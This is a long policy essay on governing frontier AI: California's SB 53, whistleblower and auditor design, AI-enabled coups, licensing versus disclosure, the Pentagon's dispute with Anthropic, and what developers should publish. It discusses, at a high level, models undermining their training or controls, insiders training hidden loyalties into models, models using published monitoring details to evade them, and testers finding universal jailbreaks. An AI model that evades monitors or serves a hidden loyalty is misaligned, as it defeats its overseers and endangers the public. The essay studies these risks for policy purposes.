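The fine works better for duties that take little effort. Publishing a tier takes almost no work, so a small fine and some bad press should normally be enough to make a company do it. But if the tier would alarm customers or oblige the company to add expensive safeguards, the company can avoid those costs by hiding it, and the fine is again too small to deter that.

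Other laws can change the calculation more. The unfair competition law lets the state seek up to $2,500 per violation, so 400 violations would match SB 53's maximum for one. An order to surrender the profits of a breach matters more because it reduces G. If the developer in the example had to hand over its $20 million, it would gain nothing by skipping the safeguard, however small the fine. But Bonta has yet to win such an order, and a developer deciding whether to release a model next week may give less weight to a judgment that could be years away.

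Customers could enforce a safety framework faster. A bank that buys access to a model can insist on a contract that lets it leave if the developer breaks its framework. But the bank still has to learn of the breach, and the developer can say that the framework never required the safeguard, as happened with GPT-5.3-Codex.

### Do companies promise less when promises bind?

Just before SB 53 took effect, Anthropic published a separate compliance framework instead of submitting its older Responsible Scaling Policy, which made detailed commitments but had no legal force. Gallagher describes the compliance framework as much thinner because it defines tiers of risk without tying them to binding safeguards. OpenAI divides its promises in a similar way. When it published its own legal framework, it said that its Preparedness Framework included practices that go beyond the law.

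Competition can also weaken a promise that has no legal force. In February 2026 Anthropic dropped its voluntary commitment to pause development if it could not meet its safety thresholds. Holden Karnofsky, who helped design the original policy, said it had created "an enormous amount of pressure to declare our systems lack relevant capabilities", though he did not believe Anthropic had given in to it. Anthropic's chief scientist, Jared Kaplan, said the company could not make such commitments alone while competitors raced ahead. SB 53 did not cause that competition, so it can be only partly responsible for weaker promises.

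A company that worried only about losing $1 million would have little reason to draft such a thin, cautious legal framework. Its lawyers probably worry more about a public finding that it broke the law, which customers would notice and other plaintiffs could use. If so, the same worry should make companies keep the promises that remain in their frameworks, and SB 53 may deter more than the size of its fines suggests.

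A strong promise is still subject to the law after a developer moves it into a voluntary document. If Anthropic said that it followed its Responsible Scaling Policy but secretly did not, it could face a deception claim much like the one Bonta has brought against OpenAI. However, Anthropic could openly change the policy just before following it would become inconvenient.

Minimum standards would limit how far a company could water down its framework. Gallagher compares AI with accounting, where companies do not write the rules their auditors apply. In the United States, an expert nonprofit writes those rules and a federal regulator oversees it. An expert body that could revise its standards quickly would partly answer an objection Gallagher attributes to Dean Ball, that AI changes too fast for policymakers to define the best standards. The body would still need to find experts who know frontier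 models well and do not depend on the companies that build them.

### What employees can safely report

A single employee could resolve some of these disputes. Someone on OpenAI's safety staff presumably knows whether the company assigned GPT-6 Astra a tier for loss of control, and could tell the Attorney General. Making such reports more likely raises p for every kind of breach, including those that leave no public trace.

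SB 53 forbids developers to silence or punish "covered employees", meaning safety staff. The law firm ZwillGen notes that this ban also applies to company policies and to both open and anonymous disclosures. Winshell (2025), in *California AI Law Created Illusion of Whistleblower Protections*, reports that late amendments narrowed who qualifies and weakened safeguards that critics had wanted.

The narrow definition of a covered employee would probably exclude an engineer whose job is to keep test servers running, even if she noticed that AI agents had reached the public internet. She would have to rely on California's general whistleblower law, which protects people who report suspected lawbreaking. But she may have no reason to think that the escape broke any law, since a developer can lose control of an agent without that counting as a reportable incident.

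SB 53 protects safety researchers only when they report a suspected breach of the law or a specific and substantial danger from a catastrophic risk. If a model escapes but harms nobody, the incident may not seem to threaten 50 lives or $1 billion in damage. The employees who see the earliest and most useful signs of trouble can therefore have the weakest protection.

Extending whistleblower protection to all staff and contractors, and to reports of any loss of control, would close much of this gap. Illinois has done part of this by protecting any employee who discloses a violation of its AI law. But even a researcher who is protected against dismissal may not be hired elsewhere after reporting their employer, since only a few companies build frontier models.

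### Who chooses and pays the verifier

An outside verifier can investigate systematically, whereas employees report what they happen to see. California does not require developers to hire a verifier, but SB 813, on independent verification organisations, and AB 1405, on a registry of auditors, prepare for outside verification.

Qualified verifiers are scarce. In June the Institute for Security and Technology warned that the audits in a proposed federal framework relied on testing methods and certified assessors that did not yet exist and would take years to develop. *Trust but Verify*, by Singer and colleagues, also concludes that California must strengthen its network of evaluators. A registry of those who offer audits cannot give them access to a developer's records or make a developer accept an unwelcome finding, so SB 813 and AB 1405 will matter most if California later makes verification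 compulsory.

Who chooses the auditor can matter more than who pays it. Suppose an auditor makes $1 million a year in profit from a developer and expects to keep the work for five years. A harsh report would lose it the client and $5 million in profit. A lenient report carries a 10% chance of a scandal that would cost the auditor $20 million, an expected loss of $2 million, so the auditor does better by being lenient. If the state assigned the auditor and the developer could not dismiss it, only the fear of scandal would remain, because the $5 million would no longer depend on the auditor's findings, even if the developer still paid the whole bill.

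Illinois and the voluntary White House accord both leave developers to choose their own auditors. AB 1 would have the state assign evaluators instead.

OpenAI's recent experiment shows how much outsiders' ability to check a developer depends on the terms of access. OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* lists the four outside organisations with which it signed agreements in November: Apollo Research, Goodfire, METR and Transluce. Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) says six of its staff will spend four months inside the company. They will look for signs that models try to undermine their own training or the controls on them, and examine training, testing and internal use. Transluce will spend six weeks on site reviewing OpenAI's internal tests for behaviour such as deception, according to its *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI*.

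Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) argues that testing the final version could not have caught the Hugging Face incident, which arose much earlier in development. An auditor who arrives a week before release would also miss a company's failure to respond to warnings during training.

OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, promised outside researchers "employee level" access, but NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) describes the actual access as much more restrictive. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, agrees that the programme, which no law required, falls short of Altman's pledge, but welcomes it and calls the participating organisations credible. OpenAI chose these organisations, and some have worked with it before. Apollo, for instance, has tested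 OpenAI's methods for preventing deceptive behaviour, which makes it better at the job but also means it has a relationship with OpenAI that it could lose.

Apollo negotiated an important protection, the right to publicly explain the conditions and limits of its work. If OpenAI withholds the records of a troubling training run, Apollo can at least tell readers that its conclusions do not cover that run. Outsiders can then tell whether Apollo found no problem or was unable to check.

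Apollo Research's *Principles for Embedded Evaluations* (2026) recommends that evaluators try to confirm or disprove developers' specific safety claims. It warns that this may achieve little if evaluators lack access or resources, or if their findings have little influence on a company's decisions. This method would suit the missing tiers. If OpenAI claimed publicly that GPT-6 Astra was in tier 1 for loss of control, an evaluator could test whether the model reliably evaded detection and, if it did, report that the claim was wrong. Without a published tier, the evaluator would first have to ask OpenAI what it was claiming.

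## Which options limit both monopoly and authoritarian misuse

If an outside evaluator confirms that a model does what its developer wants, that will not reassure people who distrust either the developer or the government that buys the model. Some of them fear that a few companies will come to control AI, and others fear that a state, or a faction within it, will use AI to escape democratic checks.

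In *Concentration of power in AI is a risk, not a solution*, the computer scientist Andy Konwinski warns of a "permissioned frontier", where researchers can work on the most capable systems only if a handful of companies let them. Training a new frontier model now costs billions of dollars, far more than a university can pay. As an example, he cites a 2026 policy that let Anthropic silently give worse answers to users who seemed to be training a competing model. Anthropic reversed the policy after researchers complained, but Konwinski objects that the company had assumed the decision was its to make.

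In *AI-Enabled Coups* (2025), Tom Davidson, Lukas Finnveden and Rose Hadshar explain how AI could help a small group seize a state. Coups have always needed many people's cooperation, and soldiers and civil servants can refuse an unlawful order or leak it. Suppose a leader wants a secret list of everyone who has given money to the opposition. If the work takes 500 analysts, any of them can tell a journalist, but if five people can do it with an AI system, the leader needs to find only five loyal people.

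Davidson, Finnveden and Hadshar describe three ways AI could enable a coup. A leader could replace officials with AI systems that openly obey only that leader. An insider could train a hidden loyalty into a model that others later trust with military or government work. Or a small group could keep the most capable system to itself and use it to plan and hack better than anyone who might resist.

Measures that limit monopoly can make authoritarian misuse easier, and vice versa. For example, an agency that can shut down models can restrain a monopolist, but a president could also use it to punish a company that refuses to help him. Amodei doubts that either governments or companies can safely have full control of AI, and wants checks on both. He cites the East India Company as one precedent for a company taking on the powers of a state.

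### Seven options compared

The table compares seven ways to limit these dangers while letting development continue. The comparison covers what each would cost a new company trying to compete with the leading developers, how much discretion it would give officials to reward or punish, and what hidden uses of power it could expose.

| Option | Cost to a new entrant | Discretion for officials | Hidden power it can expose |
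|---|---|---|---|
| Disclosure duties | Low, if small companies are exempt | Low | Training goals and new capabilities, but not classified use |
| Licensing | High, mainly because of delay | High | Unreleased models, but mostly to the regulator |
| Liability | Low at first, possibly ruinous later | Low | Company records, after harm and a lawsuit |
| Private verification | Moderate | Moderate | Company practices, if the verifier may publish |
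| Competition law | Very low; it may help entrants | Moderate | Exclusive deals and ownership ties |
| Open-weight release | Negative: entrants get a free model | Very low after release | The model's behaviour, but not who uses it or how |
| Limits on government use | Very low | Negative: it restricts officials | Government use, if inspectors have access |

Disclosure duties and limits on government use of AI are the best pair of options for limiting both monopoly and authoritarian misuse. Both place little burden on newcomers and give officials little room to favour particular companies, and limits on government use cover the classified work that disclosure misses. But neither would let anyone stop a dangerous model, so there is still a case for some power to do that.

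### Why small companies need exemptions

Suppose complying with a law costs a developer $2 million a year for lawyers, testers and report writers. That is 0.4% of revenue for a company that takes in $500 million, but 20% for one that takes in $10 million. For Anthropic, whose annualized sales had reached $65 billion by August 2026, it would be about 0.003%. A law that treated all three alike would protect the largest company from smaller competitors, which is why SB 53 reserves its heavier duties for companies with over $500 million in revenue.

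A revenue threshold can discourage growth because a company that crosses it takes on compliance costs. If the company keeps 20 cents of each dollar of revenue as profit, it needs $10 million in extra revenue to cover $2 million in compliance costs. That is 2% more revenue for a company at a $500 million threshold, but a company at a $10 million threshold would have to double its revenue. Higher thresholds therefore distort growth less, though they also exempt more companies that may have dangerous models.

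Thresholds based on computation have a different problem. Ball (2025), in *A Framework for the Private Governance of Frontier Artificial Intelligence*, points out that the amount of computation used at the frontier soon becomes ordinary, so a fixed threshold will eventually cover smaller firms that may be unable to comply. He prefers to regulate the largest companies as a whole, the entity-based approach he later developed with Ramakrishnan.

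Licensing adds the cost of waiting. Suppose a new laboratory has raised $300 million, spends $10 million a month, and waits six months for permission to release its first model. It spends $60 million in that time, which is a fifth of its money and 30 times the yearly cost of compliance in the earlier example. An established rival waiting for the same permission can keep selling its previous model.

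### The charge of regulatory capture

In August 2026 the investor Gavin Baker accused Anthropic of wanting a future in which only it and the US government decided who could use very powerful AI. He said on the *All-In* podcast that several people he trusted had told him Anthropic's Dario Amodei thought the company might one day be the only private company in the world. Kahn (2026) reports in *David Sacks says Anthropic’s Dario Amodei wants a ‘DMV for AI’* that an Anthropic executive called this "complete and utter nonsense".

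David Sacks, a co-host of the podcast and President Trump's former AI czar, accused Amodei of regulatory capture. He argued that Anthropic was using fear of AI to win strict rules that only it could easily follow, which would eliminate start-ups and open models.

Amodei replied on X on 15 August that fair institutions, such as courts, can spread power instead of concentrating it (Ma, 2026, *Dario Amodei admits AI suffers from a crisis of trust*). He said Anthropic had tried hard to propose rules that slowed the leading companies and gave smaller ones an advantage, and noted that many of the rules it had backed exempted small companies or less capable models. He conceded that AI tends to concentrate power, but said this is because models improve with the resources spent on them.

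Sacks answered that any AI agency would be a "DMV for AI", after the state offices where Americans queue for driving licences. He said developers would wait for tests and approval while China adopted no such limits. He called frontier AI "too powerful to centralize". Kahn replied that China already has stricter rules than the United States on labelling AI-generated content, and that San Francisco has more than 3,000 restaurants despite its food safety rules.

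Amodei has the stronger argument on disclosure, because a $2 million cost that falls only on large companies will not protect Anthropic from start-ups. Sacks has a better case against licensing, because a start-up that catches up with the leaders will eventually outgrow its exemption and have to wait for a licence. Kahn's comparison with restaurants is weak here. There are so few frontier developers that losing one new rival to regulation could matter a great deal, whereas a city with thousands of restaurants can lose a few with little effect on diners.

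Captured regulation can also be too weak. Anthropic's draft federal bill contains clauses on self-certified evaluators and on displacing state laws that would benefit any large developer. These clauses are better evidence of self-interest than the company's support for disclosure laws, though Anthropic plans to reword the one on state laws.

### Narayanan and Kapoor's case against licensing

In *Licensing is neither feasible nor effective for addressing AI risks* (2023), the computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor made a fuller case against "non-proliferation", the idea that only licensed organisations should be able to build the most advanced models.

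They first doubt that a government could enforce a licensing requirement. Malicious developers would train models without a license, so officials would have to watch data centres for customers who used a lot of computing power. This gets harder as training gets cheaper. Between 2012 and 2019, the cost of training an image classifier to a given standard fell by a factor of 44. At that rate, a model that costs $100 million to train today would cost about $2.3 million in seven years. Ball expects costs to fall much faster, to about a tenth within a year, which would bring the same model down to $1 million in two years. Officials would soon have too many possible developers to watch without extraordinary powers of surveillance.

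Narayanan and Kapoor conclude that licensing would offer protection for a few years at most. But those years could matter a great deal if hospitals used them to repair their software, or governments used them to stockpile vaccines. The argument shows that licensing is a temporary defence, not that it is useless.

Narayanan and Kapoor also expect licensing to concentrate the market and create new dangers. If thousands of apps ran on one model, attackers could exploit a single flaw in all of them. If many employers used the same model to screen applicants, they could all reject the same person for the same mistaken reason. A few companies would decide what chatbots may discuss, and could dismiss critics as outsiders who did not understand the technology. Narayanan and Kapoor would rather have a varied group of academics, companies and nonprofits build and test advanced models.

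Much of this concentration has happened without licensing, because training a frontier model now costs so much. A license fee would add little to a bill of several billion dollars. The stronger objection to licensing today is the discretion it gives officials. An official who can refuse a license can also delay it, ask for another test, or hint that a more helpful company would get a faster answer. A developer may give in to such pressure, leaving no formal decision to challenge in court.

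Licensing exposes unreleased models, but mainly to the regulator. This could help a faction inside the government, which might learn of a new capability months before the legislature or the public. The law would need to require officials to share what they find, at least with a legislative committee and an independent inspector.

### Liability and private verification

Liability makes a developer pay for harm it causes. A newcomer needs no permission and files no reports, so its costs are low until someone sues. A $3 million legal defence would then take 30% of a year's revenue from a company with sales of $10 million. Liability also deters small companies poorly, since a company worth $10 million can lose only that much, whether it causes $10 million of harm or $1 billion. Compulsory insurance would partly solve this problem, but would bring back a yearly cost that burdens newcomers most.

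Judges and juries decide most liability cases, which leaves officials little room for favouritism unless the state itself is suing. A lawsuit can also force a company to hand over private records, as California is trying to do with OpenAI. But the records come out only after the harm, and a settlement may keep them secret. Liability is even less useful against misuse by a government, because a dissident imprisoned after the police identified them with an AI system could hardly sue the developer.

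Ball's plan combines liability with private verification. The government would authorise several private bodies to set standards and check developers. Joining would be voluntary, but a developer that met a body's standards would be protected from lawsuits over its customers' misuse of its models. The bodies would compete on cost and method, so a newcomer could look for one that suited a small company. Joining could still become compulsory in practice if large customers refused to buy from uncertified developers.

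Officials would have some power under this plan because they would decide which verifiers could operate. But a politician who wanted to punish a developer would have to pressure its verifier, and the developer might then switch to another. Competition between verifiers would therefore protect developers from politicians, but it would also let developers choose a lenient verifier. Ball's plan includes safeguards against this. Amodei said he supports a body modelled on FINRA, a private organisation that polices US stockbrokers under the supervision of a federal agency. That body would be closer to a single industry regulator.

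A verifier can find things that no outsider could, such as a hidden loyalty that an insider trained into a model. The public learns of them only if the verifier has the right to publish. If the verifier reports only to the developer and a friendly agency, its findings may reach only people who want to keep them secret.

### Competition law and open weights

Competition law is the traditional answer to monopoly. It costs new companies almost nothing and can help them, for example by stopping a leading developer from buying its rivals or signing exclusive deals for chips. Investigators can demand contracts that show who controls whom. But US law generally allows a company to gain a monopoly by making a better product. If scale is what makes models better, as Amodei thinks, a company could dominate AI without breaking competition law.

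Officials also choose which mergers to challenge, so a president could trade approval of a deal for political help. Strict enforcement can hinder safety work too. Ball notes that developers risk breaking competition law if they share safety information with each other, so he wants a government or private body to pass it between them.

Developers can weaken their own control by releasing open-weight models. Start-ups can then build products without training a model or asking permission, and researchers can test the model without the developer watching. Governments also have difficulty withdrawing open weights. In June 2026 the Trump administration temporarily restricted foreign access to Anthropic's Fable 5, and Kahn relays a report that this led the British government to study the consequences of losing access to leading models. The administration could not have cut off people who already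 had a copy of an open-weight model.

The same permanence helps criminals and dictators. Ball explains that the developer of an open-weight model usually cannot monitor its use, and attackers can often remove its safeguards cheaply. In April 2025 he thought the benefits of open frontier models probably outweighed the added risks, but warned that this could change.

Open weights also spread power less evenly than they seem to. Amodei argues that they shift it to whoever has the most chips. If one company can run 100 copies of a free model and another can run a million, the second can do 10,000 times as much work with it. Konwinski would therefore give researchers computing power as well as access to models. He proposes a shared research institution with its own supply, funded by governments, philanthropists and companies. He accepts that it could not match the largest laboratories' budgets,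 but thinks it might find safety methods they had overlooked.

### What disclosure reveals about state power

Disclosure duties give officials little leverage over companies. An attorney general could enforce SB 53 selectively, suing a company that criticizes the governor over a missing page while ignoring a friendly company's worse mistake. But the law's fines are low, so a corrupt official could not use them to put much pressure on a company, though this also makes them a weak deterrent to violations.

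Published information could still help people notice a dangerous concentration of power. If a developer had to publish the goals it trains its models to follow, as Ball and Kokotajlo proposed, readers could check whether the models are supposed to refuse to help anyone seize power illegally, including the company's own executives and the head of state. If the developer deleted that rule, readers could ask why. Early notice of new capabilities would make it harder for a small group to keep a powerful system secret. Davidson, Finnveden and Hadshar recommend both kinds of transparency.

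Publishing a model's goals would not reveal a hidden loyalty, because nobody would list it among them. Finding one requires testing the model and investigating how the company trained it, and even then a skilled insider might hide it well.

Government use is even harder to see. Military and intelligence agencies often use special versions of commercial models, and the published rules for the public versions may not apply to these special versions. SB 53 excludes lawful federal activity from its definition of catastrophic risk. *AI Giants Work Hand-in-Hand With the Pentagon, Contracts Reveal* (Biddle, 2026) describes military agreements with OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and xAI that became public because Biddle's news outlet, The Intercept, sued for the records.

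Disclosure also works only if the people who read it can act on it. If newspapers reveal that a government is using AI to track opposition donors, judges can order it to stop and voters can vote it out. But a government that ignores court orders and controls the election may carry on. Exposure is therefore most useful early, while officials, soldiers and judges can still refuse to cooperate.

### The Pentagon's dispute with Anthropic

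In 2026 the US defence department tried to make Anthropic remove limits on how the military could use its models. *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California, 2026) lists as undisputed that US defence and intelligence agencies had used Anthropic's Claude since 2024. The terms allowed offensive cyber operations and the analysis of foreign intelligence, but banned mass surveillance of Americans and lethal autonomous warfare.

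In autumn 2025 the Defense Department asked Anthropic to allow "all lawful uses". Anthropic gave up most of its restrictions but kept two, arguing that Claude was not reliable enough for autonomous killing and that AI made possible forms of surveillance that existing law was not written to address. On 24 February 2026, Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth gave the company three days to agree. If it refused, he would label it a supply chain risk and cut it off from the department and its partners. Or he might use the Defense Production Act, which lets the government direct private industry, to compel Anthropic to provide its models without the limits.

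After Anthropic refused, President Trump ordered every federal agency on 27 February to stop using its products, and Hegseth banned defence contractors from doing any business with it, including business unrelated to the military. OpenAI made its own deal with the Pentagon within hours, according to Fortune's *Judge* (2026).

Anthropic sued in two courts under different laws, with opposite results so far. In California on 27 August, Judge Rita Lin ruled that the government had illegally retaliated against the company for its public criticism and had denied it a fair process. She accepted that the department could choose another supplier, but the department's whole justification was a four-page memo that officials wrote after two of the three actions it was meant to support. Lin also found Hegseth's threats inconsistent, because using the Defense Production Act would have implied that Anthropic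 was essential to national security, while the label implied that it was a danger.

On 25 September a federal appeals court in Washington voted two to one to uphold a separate designation. Stanciuc (2026), in *Appeals court upholds Pentagon supply chain risk label on Anthropic*, reports that the majority thought the department had acted over a contract term it considered essential, not over the company's views on regulation. The majority also noted that Claude's built-in restrictions had more than once stopped it from doing what government users asked. Lin had described one such incident, at the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention, and found that the agency was using the ordinary commercial version.

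On 13 October, Anthropic asked the full appeals court to rehear the case, and Morse (2026), in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic's Case Next?*, expects the court to agree. The case was still open as of November, according to the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*. The Department of War had planned to move all its classified AI work off Anthropic by October, as Vincent (2026) reports in *DOD poised to move all classified AI workloads off Anthropic by October*, so Anthropic may not get that work back even if it wins.

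The government put this pressure on a developer without a licensing law. It used its power as a customer and its control over contractors, and it threatened to use a law meant for essential supplies. Opponents of licensing are right that officials can abuse regulatory power, but rejecting new regulation would not have prevented this dispute.

Anthropic's limits were also weaker than they looked. Lin found that Anthropic could not enforce them technically and could not directly see how the department used Claude. If an analyst had used the model for mass surveillance, the company might never have known. And because a rival was willing to sign within hours, one company's refusal could do little to restrain the government.

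The appeals court's majority wrote that balancing the competing risks was the job of the president and the defence secretary, which is a fair objection to leaving such limits to companies. A company that can veto military operations has the kind of unelected power that Konwinski fears. If the public wants a ban on AI surveillance, Congress should write it, so that it binds every supplier and administration.

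### Limits on the government's own use

The phrase "all lawful uses" protects people only as far as the law does. In a brief supporting Anthropic, the civil liberties groups ACLU and CDT (2026) argued that existing law does not adequately protect people in the United States from AI surveillance. For example, Amodei notes that US agencies can buy personal data that people have shared with private companies and analyse it in bulk. Nobody used to have time to read it all, but an AI system could combine purchases, movements and messages into a detailed account of each person's life.

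Amodei would close this loophole and ban the use of fully autonomous weapons against Americans. He accepts that democracies may need such weapons against foreign enemies, but wants courts and legislatures, not only commanders, to oversee them. A judge or legal panel might control an off switch, or developers might train the systems to recognise legitimate oversight. He also thinks that anyone facing government action should have access to AI at least as capable as the government's. Otherwise, a small business whose lawyer had read twenty relevant cases could face a tax agency whose AI had read them all.

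These limits apply to agencies, so they would place very little burden on a new developer. They could even help a start-up that depends on one government contract and would struggle to refuse an improper demand. They also reduce officials' discretion.

But agencies can break such laws in secret. To expose violations, a law would need to require agencies to record how they use AI and let inspectors from outside the chain of command read the records, including classified ones. The inspectors could publish totals without revealing operations, such as how many people's data an agency had analysed and in how many of those cases it had a warrant. Employees would need a safe way to report violations. A president who controls both the agency and the inspectors could defeat the system, so the inspectors should answer to the legislature or the courts.

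### Safeguards for the power to stop a model

If a government can order a shutdown, the law should limit its grounds for doing so. Amodei would limit them to the four risks in his testing plan, so an agency could not suspend a model because its answers embarrassed the president. A dishonest official could still invent a cybersecurity problem, so the law should also require evidence, such as a test result from an outside evaluator.

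Suppose that Calder, the fictional developer, refuses to help a state's police monitor protesters. A week later, officials suspend its model, claiming that it poses a hacking risk. If they must publish the order and the test it was based on, journalists and rival developers can check whether other models with the same result are still on sale. The agency may have to redact details that would help an attacker, but a judge and a legislative committee should see the full version. Officials should also record their reasons before they act, so that they can't put together a justification afterwards, as Lin found the defence department had done.

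A time limit would make the threat of suspending a company's sales less frightening. Calder earns about $5.5 million a day, so suspending all its sales would cost it about $77 million over 14 days and $1 billion over six months. Most companies would probably give in before six months had passed. The law could let officials act immediately in an emergency but make the order expire after 14 days unless a judge renewed it. Officials would have to prove that the danger remained, and could not reissue the same order to avoid doing so.

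Without such a deadline, courts are a slow and uncertain check. Lin temporarily blocked the measures against Anthropic while she considered the case, but the appeals court refused to do the same in April. It weighed the financial harm to one company against the danger of judges managing military technology during a war. Its final ruling came more than six months after the designation. A shutdown law should therefore specify how quickly judges must decide and how far they should defer to the agency. Judges have less reason to defer when the order concerns a commercial model used by the public than when the army is choosing its own tools.

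Licensing also needs protection against delay. An agency could publish the date of each application and decision, so that anyone could see whether the president's critics waited longer. If the agency missed a deadline, the developer could ask a court to decide. Granting the license automatically would be faster, but it could allow the release of a dangerous model whenever the agency fell behind. Keeping the licensing agency separate from the departments that buy AI would also help, because a developer could then turn down a military contract without risking its license to sell to other customers.

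## What should be published, and what the law lets a state compel

Publishing information can restrain both companies and governments, but publishing some facts does harm. In the United States, the Constitution also limits what a state can make a company publish.

### Details that help attackers

Suppose a developer uses a filter to block requests for help with biological weapons. It can publish how often the filter fails in tests, which is useful to customers and officials and tells an attacker little. But if it also publishes the patterns the filter looks for, an attacker can write a request that avoids them. Jacob Charnock and colleagues point out in *What Should Frontier AI Developers Disclose About Internal Deployments?* that the attacker could also be an AI model. A model with goals its developer did not intend could use a description of the company's monitoring to get around it.

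Secrecy also hides flaws from people who would fix them, but a developer can show its safeguards to a few trusted testers without publishing them. Charnock and colleagues describe how David Rein of METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, spent three weeks attacking some of Anthropic's internal monitoring and security systems and found several new vulnerabilities. Anthropic and OpenAI also gave British and American government testers access to non-public versions of their filters. The testers found universal jailbreaks, prompts that defeat a safeguard across many kinds of request, and the companies used the findings to strengthen their defences.

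### Trade secrets and embarrassing facts

Competitors can learn a lot from a few disclosed facts. If a developer reported how it divided its computing power among its models, rivals might learn of a new training run well before the model's release. A list of data sources could also help them. A rival that learned which archive had made a model better at coding could license the same archive without repeating the experiments that showed its value, and developers would then have less reason to pay for such experiments.

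How much disclosure could harm a developer depends on how detailed it is. xAI, which is challenging California's training-data law, AB 2013, argues that even a partial account of its sources could show rivals what to collect. But the law requires only a high-level summary, and xAI's published summary names broad groups such as public internet data and third-party material, according to *Can California force AI companies to reveal their training data?* (Popular AI, 2026). California's lawyers reply that xAI has not identified a specific secret it would have to reveal.

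Developers may also want to hide facts that merely embarrass them. Charnock and colleagues suggest that outside reviewers could agree to keep such findings confidential, which may make companies more willing to let them in. That can be a reasonable concession in return for access, but bad publicity is also one of the few ways a disclosure law changes conduct, so embarrassment is a poor reason to redact a document meant for the public. SB 53 does not allow redactions for that reason, though a developer that makes its own redactions might call an embarrassing fact a trade secret.

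### News of a rival's progress

Publication could also make developers less careful by showing them how close their rivals are. *Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) models teams that compete to build the first very powerful AI and can move faster by taking fewer precautions. In the model, the danger can rise as teams learn more about one another's capabilities, and even about their own.

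In the model, each of n teams has a random capability, c, between 0 and a maximum, µ. Each team then chooses a level of safety, s, from 0 (no precautions) to 1 (complete safety). The team with the highest score, c − s, builds its AI first. That AI works with probability s and otherwise causes a disaster.

A team values its own success at 1, a disaster at 0, and a rival's success at 1 − e, where e is enmity. When e is 1, the team considers a rival's success as bad as a disaster. When µ is large, skill matters more than cutting corners.

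Suppose first that everyone knows everyone's capability, and that the leader is ahead of the second team by ∆. To match the leader's score, the second team would have to cut its own safety to s − ∆, where s is the leader's safety. It would then succeed with probability s − ∆. If it lets the leader win instead, its expected payoff is s(1 − e). The leader can afford to be only as safe as the point where these two payoffs are equal:

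s − ∆ = s(1 − e)

So the leader chooses a safety level of s = ∆/e, where ∆ is its lead, or complete safety if the lead is at least e. With e = 1 and a lead of 0.3, it chooses a safety level of 0.3 and runs a 70% risk of disaster. If it chose 0.5, its rival could win with a safety level just below 0.2, and would prefer an almost 20% chance of success to certain defeat. A close race is therefore dangerous when the teams can see that it is close.

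If no team knows any capability, including its own, they all choose the same safety level, so each wins with probability 1/n. If one team cuts its safety by a small amount, ε, its chance of winning rises by ε/µ, and winning instead of losing is worth se. But the cut also lowers its expected payoff by ε/n, because it wins one time in n and its AI is then more likely to cause a disaster. The gain and the loss balance when se/µ = 1/n, which gives s = µ/(en), or complete safety if that figure is above 1.

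In between, each team may know only its own capability. Weak teams then take large risks and strong teams take small ones.

The table applies the formulas from Armstrong and colleagues to three races. The bitter rivals have e = 1 and µ = 2. The milder rivals have e = 0.5, so they mind losing less, but µ = 0.5, so cutting corners helps them more than skill does.

| What each team knows | Risk of disaster: two bitter rivals | Five bitter rivals | Two milder rivals |
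|---|---|---|---|
| No team's capability | 0% | 60% | 50% |
| Only its own capability | 33% | 67% | 78% |
| Every team's capability | 42% | 67% | 67% |

Developers today know fairly well what their own models can do, so a disclosure law would move them from the second row of the table to the third. With two bitter rivals, the risk rises from 33% to 42%. With five, it barely changes. With two milder rivals, it falls from 78% to 67%, because a developer that can see it is comfortably ahead no longer needs to take risks.

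The model therefore does not support secrecy in general. In the model, reducing enmity between teams always makes the race safer, and Armstrong and colleagues add that secrecy can make it harder for teams to build trust and reach agreements.

The model also leaves out much of how the current industry works. Its teams choose their precautions once and race to a single finish, while real developers release one AI model after another and face customers, courts and regulators. It also deals with knowledge of capabilities, whereas SB 53 mostly makes developers publish information about their precautions. A report on a rival's careful testing might even reassure a developer that it can be careful too without falling behind.

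Rivals can test a released model themselves, so its system card reveals little new about what it can do. Information about unreleased models is more likely to speed up a race between developers. Charnock and colleagues worry that if a developer saw a competitor move much more computing power to internal AI research, it might feel forced to do the same. California's proposed SB 27 would make such figures public every month, but its cap on research computing would limit how much computing power a rival could move in response.

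### What to publish about internal models

Charnock and colleagues propose what developers should disclose about the models they use for sensitive internal work, such as AI research or generating training data. The table sorts their main examples by audience.

| Audience | Information | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Public | Worrying behaviours the developer watches for, and its planned responses; general types of safeguard; broad differences in ability from released models; share of changes to the training process that an expert reviews | Very useful to outsiders, with little risk to the company |
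| Public, summarised or redacted | Tasks the models perform; division of computing power; internal governance and audits | Full details could reveal research plans or working methods |
| Public after a short delay | Whether an internal model belongs to the same family as a released one | Early news could reveal a new training run |
| Regulators and trusted evaluators only | Designs of monitors and filters; details of how models work in the training process; exact computing hours | Could help attackers or rivals, or intensify a race |

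Under one proposal, developers would publish a new report whenever they significantly change how they use their internal models, and at least every 90 days. A separate report would suit this schedule better than a system card, because a company can change its internal use many times between releases. The extra work should be modest, since large developers already send California a confidential summary of the risks from internal use every quarter and could publish a redacted version.

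Three weeks of expert attacks on a monitoring system belong in the bottom row, but the public could still learn that the attacks took place and whether the developer had fixed the flaws. Disclosing that a test took place while withholding its details would make many confidential subjects partly public.

The proposal lets developers decide what to publish until the risks of disclosure are clearer, so a developer could move an inconvenient fact to the bottom row by citing security. A legislature could reduce this problem by listing the items that must always be public and having an official or outside auditor check the redactions. The list could reasonably start with the first row, whose review figure, for example, would show whether people still check the changes AI systems make to the training of their successors.

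### The case for opening almost everything

A METR staff member argues the opposite in a discussion of Plan A on the blog Planned Obsolescence. Plan A is a proposal by the AI Futures Project for the United States and China to regulate frontier AI jointly. It would let anyone see almost everything an AI researcher can see, including training code and model designs, and run the same experiments. Model weights and customer data would stay protected.

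The writer had just helped METR assess the risk of losing control of models at OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind and Meta. METR had to write its questions in advance, and each needed an obvious connection to that risk, so METR could not just ask a company to describe its training process in detail. Lawyers and communications staff reviewed the answers. For months, while the companies decided on redactions, only a small group at METR could discuss the material. Once more people could read it, they raised many points the group had missed. A friend compared the process to checking a building's security by asking the owners about unlocked doors, without seeing the blueprints.

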